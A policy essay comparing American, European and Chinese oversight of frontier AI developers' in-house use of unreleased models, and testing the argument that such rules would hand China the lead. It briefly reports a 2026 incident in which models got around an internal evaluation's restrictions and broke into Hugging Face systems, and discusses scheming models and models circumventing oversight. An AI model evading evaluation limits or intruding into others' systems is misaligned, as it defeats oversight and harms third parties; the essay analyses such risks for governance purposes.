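# US and Chinese oversight of AI developers' in-house frontier work

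## The race objection and the work it concerns

Most frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, are in the United States or China. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Most debate about regulating these companies concerns their products, such as what a chatbot may say to a child or who pays when a self-driving car hits somebody. A separate debate concerns what a company may do with a model it has not released. Opponents of American rules on unreleased models often argue that Chinese competitors face no such rules, so a rule would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Whether this objection holds depends on what Chinese law, officials and the Communist Party require of models that never leave the company, and on how much a rule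 would slow American developers.

### Work that stays inside the company

In-house use means a developer's use of its own unreleased model for research, coding, testing or operations. Much of the literature calls this "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines the term as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Such a model may run with different safeguards and permissions from the version that customers eventually get. Only some employees, or other AI systems, can access it, and the company can use it for its most valuable work.

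That work is mostly AI research. Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a laboratory has, so a model that does part of their job speeds up development of the next model, which can do more of it. A company that starts ahead can therefore pull further ahead. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI systems when Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025. They expect competition to make companies hold back some releases, in which case a few of the strongest models might only ever be used in-house.

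Rules for AI products rely on people outside the company being able to use the products. Customers complain, journalists and academics run tests, and a regulator can buy a subscription. None of these people can examine a model that only the developer's staff can reach. Stix and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, for the claim that the public knows very little about internal deployments. They think it plausible that companies scrutinise in-house models less carefully than released ones, but they admit that no public evidence shows whether this is so, and outsiders have no way to check.

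Their main worry about in-house work is that a company will unknowingly use a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to build or check its successors. They also describe a company that quickly automates its own research and gathers a great deal of power before any government notices. Both dangers could arise before a product launches, so a law that applies only from launch would come too late.

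The incidents of 2026 that drew attention to in-house use arose largely in testing. In July, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts. This makes the definition of deployment important, because many laws apply when a company "deploys" a model. Stix and colleagues read more than twenty American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, and found that in most of them the word could cover more than a public or commercial release; a few definitions expressly include internal use. Testing is a harder case because engineers running an evaluation have not yet put the model to work, and the company may not have decided whether it will. A rule that applies only from that decision onward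 might not cover the July evaluation.

### Four premises

The race objection is the argument that regulating in-house use at American companies would hand the lead to Chinese companies that face no such rules. The argument needs four premises:

1. The rule slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers face no comparable constraint.
3. The American lead therefore shrinks, the lead being the time, in months, by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones on a stated measure.
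4. That loss outweighs the risk that the rule averts.

American technology companies made the same argument before frontier models became a concern. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collected examples around 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a press photographer captured, included the line that a break-up of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that people who worried about big American firms should realise that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, published a white paper opposing antitrust bills on national security grounds. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against a federal privacy bill.

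The premise about China held up poorly in that round. By 2022 Beijing had tightened antitrust enforcement against its own national champions, Alibaba and Tencent, and had built up a body of data protection law, while American lobbyists were describing Chinese companies as free to do what they liked with data. This doesn't show how China treats an unreleased model, but it does suggest that the premise deserves checking each time somebody uses it.

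Different people have made the race objection's claims about delay, China's conduct and the stakes. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, is usually cited on delay. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that "every month counts", with the United States only months ahead. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, wrote on 13 July that Beijing uses state power to secure "as much asymmetry as possible" for Chinese companies (NIPP, 2026). It was arguing against bilateral agreements with China, which it expects Beijing to sign and then evade, but the same view of China supports the objection to domestic rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the strongest claim about the stakes, calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley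 sold Washington an AI race* reports.

Trump has made the race objection in brief remarks. In September 2026 he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and before his talks with Xi Jinping that month he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). When CBS asked him in November about AI leaders who say the technology threatens human survival, he answered, "It's all between us and China." Hindustan Times' *China’s Jensen Huang Caper* complains that he did not explain the remark.

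Trump's administration has been less consistent in its actions than he has been in his remarks. At first it opposed limits on the laboratories, citing China. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company would not release it publicly. An executive order on voluntary testing followed. So people who accept the race objection can still decide that some oversight is worth having, because their view of the fourth premise, about what outweighs what, can change when the risk becomes concrete.

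All of these remarks concern AI regulation or the pace of AI in general. The first premise looks stronger for in-house use than for products. A rule about chatbots delays sales, but a rule that keeps a new model from a company's own researchers delays work on the next model. If advantages compound as Stix and colleagues describe, that delay could grow. This holds only if the rule keeps the model from the researchers, which a duty to write a report would not do.

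### Opposing every rule, or wanting a lead first

People who reason from the race want different policies. Andreessen, and Trump in his September remarks, treat the race as a reason to leave AI alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, starts from the same rivalry but calls for tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one, in order to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic predicts that a neck-and-neck race would make governments reluctant to pass safety policy "for fear of falling behind". It expects a protected lead to remove that fear, so that governments can then pass rules.

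Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated this position more precisely in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allows; beyond that point, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. OpenAI reportedly now also supports limits on China's access to advanced chips, while calling for safety rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of these safety views are sincere, but that the companies holding them are also commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese. Neither point settles whether the premises of the race objection are true.

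The weakness of the lead-first position is that nobody says how long a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be to start regulating the pace of development. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one had a clear answer. The policies on offer implied that a larger lead was always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating speed. If she is right, the two camps would end up with the same law despite their different stated goals. Anthropic does give a figure of 12 to 24 months, but it is a target for export policy, with no indication of which rules would become acceptable once the country reached it.

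### Is the premise about China true?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a version of the argument that he often hears: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. He adds that very clever people in the industry tell him they are not China experts, then defend American strategy based on a claim about China.

His version also swaps one claim for another. The claim that China will not slow down is about pace, while the claim that Chinese developers face no comparable constraint is about rules, and a government can impose many rules while urging its companies to hurry. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, describes Beijing in roughly those terms. In her view, China takes AI risk seriously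 and plans much more regulation, but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. That will discourage someone who wants a joint slowdown, but it leaves open the question of a testing or reporting rule for in-house models.

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America who studies Chinese technology policy (not the David Sacks of "every month counts"), denies the premise most directly. In the Financial Times in November 2026, she said she often hears Western commentators claim that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She said this claim serves as a pretext for blocking new safeguards in the United States. She had earlier described Washington more bluntly to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

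Censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation, she writes, and the official review before a launch is mainly meant to check that a model complies with it. But she points to a September report on frontier AI risks linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the CAC, the country's internet regulator and also a Party body). The report covers attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control, and a Western reader could take it for an American or European safety memo. She also cites rules on companion chatbots that led some worried companies to pull their AI agents from app stores, and a ruling by the Supreme People's Court that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm.

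This is good evidence against the idea that China does not care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence about in-house use. Companion chatbots, liability for injuries and review before launch all concern systems that have reached the public or are about to. Of her examples, only the risk report and a related safety framework deal with dangers that could arise inside a laboratory, and she describes a call for evaluation and monitoring there, with no penalty attached. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, similarly notes that registration and testing apply to most new public-facing models. He also reports that Chinese companies, like American ones, are working on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, though they think its decisive stage is a long way off. A Chinese laboratory could do that work for months with a model it had no plans to launch, and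 the public-facing rules would not apply.

An opinion piece in the New York Times on 23 November disputed the premise of the race objection, arguing that China will also panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans who fear a slowdown should be patient. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, a commentary in Chinese state media, ridiculed the forecast while crediting China with robust safety measures. Even if the forecast is right, a future clampdown does not constrain Chinese companies today.

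To test the premise one has to say what "comparable" means. Identical wording is too much to ask of two legal systems this different, and a count of regulations is too little, since China would win it easily without necessarily reaching a single unreleased model. Four questions, put to every rule on either side, give a fairer test:

- What triggers it? A launch, a training run, an internal test and an accident are all possible answers.
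- What do officials get to see? This could be a form, test results or the model itself.
- Can they stop the work?
- What does breaking it cost?

A rule can specify exactly when it applies without requiring anything. Trump's 2026 executive order provides for thirty days of government oversight before a model's deployment, but a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that participation is voluntary, so a company that declines breaks no rule and faces no penalty.

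The power to stop the work affects the race more than the other three powers do. A reporting duty probably takes some of a laboratory's staff time. An official who can hold a model back from the company's own researchers can delay the company by months, and an American rule of that kind would need a Chinese counterpart of similar force for the burden to be even. With an American rule that requires only a report, the United States could keep its lead even if China had nothing like it.

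## What American and European rules ask about in-house use

The American and European rules relevant to in-house use differ in legal standing. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary testing scheme and a voluntary accord with the largest companies. A Senate bill would require companies to hand over models for evaluation.

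*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four frameworks handle in-house use: the AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), the Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The paper dates from January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. It finds the same gaps in all four. It is often unclear when the rules cover in-house use, the checks come at set moments although in-house models change continuously, and officials lack the information they would need to know what to ask. Kwon and Casper attribute these gaps to habits inherited from product regulation, in which a company's legal duties begin when it sells what it has developed.

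### Three gaps and the clauses behind them

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Companies must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so purely in-house use never triggers one. Both laws have separate provisions on in-house use, including one that concerns a company's review of its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it might refer to the duration or volume of use, how closely the model is integrated with the company's other systems, or how much staff rely on its output. A research team that tries out a new model for a month could plausibly claim that its use isn't extensive.

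AIREA's scope problem comes from two mismatched definitions. Section 3(7) covers anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a company that trains a very large model only to automate its own research. Section 4(a) would require that company to give officials its code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. But the bill's sanction is a ban on deployment, which section 3(8) defines as release "outside the custody of the developer". A company that refused the request and kept the model in-house would break the law without triggering the ban.

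An example from the paper illustrates the timing problem. A company assesses a model in January. Throughout February it fine-tunes the model daily, gives it new tools and changes how staff use it. By March the model may be able to do much more than the one the company assessed, though no single change was large. Companies can also copy an in-house model into several variants and develop each one separately. Under SB 53, the company sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures (section 22757.12(a)(6)), and Kwon and Casper worry that it could call every small step immaterial. The gap in the statute is wider than that, because these disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany deployment. Even a change the company considers substantial doesn't require a new report while the model stays in-house.

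The European code of practice does better on paper. Its signatories must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools or more computing power at the time of use. But this applies only if the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety justification no longer holds, and the provider makes that judgement.

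Regulators' lack of information may be the hardest gap to close. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, then demands documents to check whether the company complies. With in-house models, the regulator needs the documents to establish that the law applies. AIREA would let officials request almost anything, but only from companies they already know to be covered. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful in-house model for years before a whistleblower or an eventual release revealed it. The state laws require companies to send in reports unprompted, but these are summaries without the underlying test data. In Europe, the detailed report, with evaluation results, is due when a company places a model on the market. Before that, officials mostly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

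Companies in other industries have to show regulators much more. Kwon and Casper cite the inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants, and the trial protocols that drug companies must submit before they test on people. They concede that AI is a harder case in one respect, because a model that speeds up the work on its successor is in operation and under development at the same time, so any line between research and use will look arbitrary to somebody. They also accept that companies have real trade secrets to protect, but they regard this as a solvable problem because nuclear, banking and drug regulators routinely handle confidential material.

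### The AI Act and a company's own use

The AI Act regulates AI systems, such as coding tools, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. A company takes on duties for a system when it sells the system or "puts it into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that deploying an AI system in-house in the EU brings it under the Act.

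A company might reply that its in-house work is research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but that exemption ends once the company puts the system to work. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper read this as covering, for instance, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that helps engineers build the company's next product. The word "sole" supports their narrow reading, since a laboratory that sells its models would struggle to argue that it develops them only for science.

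The Act's rules on systemic risks, its term for the gravest dangers, apply to general-purpose models and reach in-house use less directly. Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing such models on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since in-house use normally involves tools, permissions and connections to company infrastructure, most working in-house models would qualify.

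But Recital 97 also contains an exception that weakens this reading. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. Whether this exempts a model doing AI research depends on the word "essential". A company could argue that it would have built its next product without the model, only more slowly, while a regulator could argue that a model that writes most of a product's code is essential to it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves, so the argument could go either way, and a company planning to keep its best model in-house would have a reasonable case for exemption.

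The definition concerns own use in the EU, but most researchers at American frontier developers work in California. A model that only they use is arguably outside the Act until the company offers it, or a system built on it, to Europeans. The Act mainly reaches American companies as sellers, which limits what it adds to the comparison with China.

For models already within the Act's scope, the code of practice does cover the period before launch. Signatories agree to assess and mitigate systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They define their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, so a company could classify its offices as a low-risk environment and apply lighter safeguards there. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the Act's requirements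 some other way.

European officials have stronger powers than American ones once the Act applies. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on the market, but a request for mitigation could in principle change how a company uses a model internally. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

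### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws are clearer about in-house use but carry much smaller penalties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts its main duties on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Because the definition includes development and use, it covers models that the developer never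 releases.

Each of these companies must publish a plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, for handling such risks. The plan has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", and how it keeps unreleased weights secure. The company decides what the plan contains, but the state can fine it for breaking the plan. The company can rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company under competitive pressure could therefore lawfully lower its standards, but it would have to do so in public.

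New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this wording. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amendment also adopted California's revenue test. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, says the other two states have no equivalent to its compulsory yearly audit. The table sets out the differences that matter for in-house use. The Illinois details on filing and reporting come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act the governor signed.

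| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Before developing or operating a model | No filing | Disclosure statement naming the company, its owners and its contacts | Disclosure statement |
| Regular report on in-house use | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but officials must agree to another schedule | The same, with agreement by the state's emergency management agency |
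| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Kwon and Casper describe the California and New York reports as quarterly. That is the default, but a Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so officials learn only about what the company has chosen to assess. The summaries are confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law and restricts them to officials with a specific need to see them. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents journalists and independent researchers from checking what a company has told the state about its unreleased models.

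Close readers of SB 53 disagree about how far officials can check companies' claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes a design in which companies manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify what they claim. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the law. On in-house use, the text supports Kwon and Casper. The Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement, but the Office of Emergency Services has no right to inspect a model or demand the test results behind a summary. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a danger or violation to the Attorney General. New York's act has no such protection. For now, California is most likely to learn that a summary is wrong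 from one of these protected employees. *Trust but Verify* itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, secure more information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

In New York, no large developer "may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. This is the only clause in the California and New York laws that applies before a model is built. The statement identifies the company and its owners but gives no information about the model, and the act does not provide for officials to approve or refuse it. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The filing is useful because it gives officials a list of whom to ask, and Kwon and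 Casper identify the lack of such a list as a weakness in California. The act also lets New York's new AI office consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so the requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

The Illinois audit will be the first compulsory inspection of a developer by someone who doesn't work for it. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish the report, with appropriate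 redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Because the company's plan must cover in-house use, the audit should cover it too. An auditor could find that engineers started using a model before the company had finished the assessment its plan requires. But the audit checks only whether the company has followed its plan and met its reporting duties, so the auditor doesn't have to test any models, and a company with an undemanding plan can pass easily. The audit is also annual, so a company could start using a model and retire it between audits.

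None of the three laws appears to let officials halt in-house work, which matters for the race objection. California's contains no clause that would allow it, and New York's provides only for civil penalties. Latham & Watkins likewise mention only penalties, enforceable by the state's Attorney General, in describing enforcement in Illinois. A developer that reports what it should and follows its own plan can use a new model from the day it finishes training, unless its plan contains a waiting period. The laws therefore seem unlikely to delay its research by even a month.

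The three state laws might also burden foreign companies. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". If so, a Chinese company with a large enough model and enough revenue would have to give California the same summaries as OpenAI. That partly answers the complaint about an uneven burden, but it probably has little practical effect on in-house use. New York's act applies only to models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which excludes a model developed and used only in Hangzhou. The text of California's law has no such limit, but the state's attorney general would struggle to learn of a violation inside a Chinese laboratory and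 might struggle to collect the penalty.

### What Washington can do

The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, opens by attributing American leadership in part to a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The thirty-day testing is voluntary under the order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes the clause stating that nothing in the testing section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

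Under the scheme, the National Security Agency and other federal bodies build a classified benchmark of models' ability to attack computer systems and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then ask whether their model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, and help the government choose those partners. Tom's Hardware reported that Trump abandoned an earlier draft with a 90-day window.

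This scheme doesn't cover in-house use, even for a company that volunteers. The thirty days count back from a release, so the period never begins for a model that isn't released. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability. A model that was excellent at designing training runs but ordinary at hacking might not qualify, although Stix and colleagues worry most about that kind of model.

Other testing follows the same pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that these evaluations take place before release and that the executive order's assessments may build on them. The testing began under the Biden administration and has continued under one whose rhetoric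 on AI safety is very different. CAISI's evaluators see unreleased models, which is more than California's officials can insist on. But these are models that a company intends to release, and its own researchers may already have been using them for weeks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to addressing in-house conduct. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. These measures govern a whole company, so they could cover unreleased models in a way that a test before launch can't. But the accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, whereas Illinois's similar auditors are backed by statute.

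Officials can also act after something has gone wrong. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Commission can compel companies to produce documents, which may describe models that no customer has used. An investigation can begin before a launch and doesn't depend on a company's own summary. Its weakness is that somebody must first suspect a problem. It is also unpredictable, so a company can't plan its research around it as it can around a reporting deadline. Critics of regulation tend to count statutes when they compare the two countries, but they should also count this power on the American side, particularly if they count informal pressure on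 the Chinese side.

### Stronger proposals, and what they would cost

Most proposals to strengthen these rules would give officials more information. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies send regulators the evaluation data and methods behind their summaries, and keep logs of changes to in-house models that an inspector could audit. They also suggest that duties could begin when a model does work that the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the activity. But officials would depend on the company to tell them that any of this had happened. A threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it is a crude measure of danger. Kwon and Casper present both options without choosing between them.

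Stix and colleagues addressed their proposals to the companies and left open whether governments should eventually step in. They drew on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which apply before a product reaches the public and limit who may handle it inside the organisation. Under their proposals, a company would test a model for scheming before using it in-house and restrict access to staff who need it, possibly with security clearance. A new internal board would oversee decisions about in-house use, and a separate team would monitor what happens afterwards. Before in-house use begins, the company would give selected government agencies a description of the model's capabilities and safeguards, and would agree emergency plans with them. In return, Stix and colleagues suggest, the government could offer help with energy supply and security, which would matter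 to companies that are short of electricity and worried about Chinese espionage.

Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei put it first among the steps in "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. Evaluators on site could follow a model as it changes, which would address the timing problem better than any quarterly report. Much depends on details such as who pays them, which models they can open, and whether they may go to the government when they find something. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also end it, and would be most tempted to when the evaluators were causing delays.

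These proposals would affect the speed of research very differently. Fuller reports, logs and embedded evaluators all let the work continue while somebody watches. A scheming test that must finish before researchers may use the model delays every generation of models, and how much it shrinks the lead depends on whether it takes two days or two months. Nobody knows how long such a test would need to be to give a reliable answer. A company that now begins using a model while its release tests are still running would have to wait for them to finish, which is a new burden. Kwon and Casper play this down, writing that oversight of in-house use is not about "creating new compliance burdens" because it would only extend to in-house models the precautions that companies already take before a release.

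Kwon and Casper list a penalty that would slow the technical race far less than a ban on in-house use. Regulators could bar a company from releasing products until it showed that it was handling its in-house models properly. The company would lose sales, but its researchers could carry on working. This would have little effect on a developer that had decided to keep its best model to itself and could afford to wait for the revenue. Kwon and Casper also mention fines in proportion to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their in-house systems can do. All of these penalties depend on somebody detecting the violation, so they regard whistleblower protection as essential.

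## Chinese rules that begin when a model reaches the public

China regulates chatbots and other generative AI mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC issued them jointly with six other government bodies, including the economic planning commission and the Ministry of Public Security. The measures are the basis for filing (*bei'an*), under which the CAC assesses and records a generative AI service before a company offers it to the public. People who say Beijing checks AI models before launch usually mean this procedure.

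### The clause that exempts in-house use

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, where those services generate text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, industry associations, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and similar organisations that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering a service based on it to the mainland public. The quotations come from the English translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

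The exemption covers use as well as research. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) exempts both research and development (研发) and application (应用), provided the organisation has not offered a service to the public. When a company's engineers have an unreleased model write code for its successor, they are applying the technology, and the Measures require nothing of them. Three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), read the clause the same way in *平衡与发展*, published the month the Measures came out. They thought it would greatly lighten the compliance burden during model research and reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. They were probably thinking of ordinary offices, but the wording applies equally to a laboratory that is automating its own research.

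The Chinese exemption is much broader than the EU AI Act's exemption for systems built solely for research. It has no limit on a model's size, its capabilities or how long a company may use it, so it covers a frontier model that is good at hacking as well as a factory's translation tool.

The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was stricter in several respects. It required the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, which considers that effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and Baidu, which had just released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final text requires only "effective measures" to increase those qualities in training data. Duan, Cai and Jin, the Han Kun lawyers, also attribute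 the explicit exemption to public comments on the draft.

The politics of that summer resembled the American debate. ChatGPT had convinced Chinese leaders that their companies were behind, the United States had just restricted chip exports, and the economy was weak. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan took the title of an analysis of the new rules from a phrase common in Party circles, meaning roughly that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This is a Chinese version of the race objection, and officials largely accepted it. AI research in China is lightly regulated partly because the government feared that Chinese developers would lose to American developers.

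Article 22 of the Measures defines generative AI technology, providers and users, but not "the public". The Measures cover services offered through a programming interface, so a company can't avoid them by selling to software developers instead of consumers. But Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, that services built for a single client company do not appear in the registry. A laboratory could therefore probably give one business partner access to an unreleased model without filing it.

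### From a finished model to a filed service

Under Article 17, providers launching a service for the Chinese public must file it if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly that it could sway what people think or bring them out onto the street. The April draft had required a security assessment from anyone offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower wording seems to have made little difference for general chatbots, since almost any of them can discuss politics with a large audience. Qian describes filing as compulsory for all public-facing models.

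The route depends on whose model the company uses. If it trained or fine-tuned the model itself, it applies through its local cyberspace office and completes a national filing with the CAC. If it only builds an app on a model someone else has already filed, the local office registers the app. The company also has to enter its algorithm in a registry the CAC created in 2022 for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on Douyin. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, officials learned from running that registry which information about algorithms was useful to them and which interventions were technically feasible.

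The longest part of the process is the security assessment. Its methods come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, proposed and administers it. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard applies to service providers, and officials and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check them.

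The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image and spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must refresh every month. The bank includes at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870.

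| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
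| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it is less lenient than it looks because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. The provider must also screen what users type, using keywords or other software, and suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material. The two refusal tests prevent a model from passing by refusing every political question, because the questions it has to answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Developers therefore have to train a model to discuss the political system in acceptable terms while refusing anything that obviously invites subversion.

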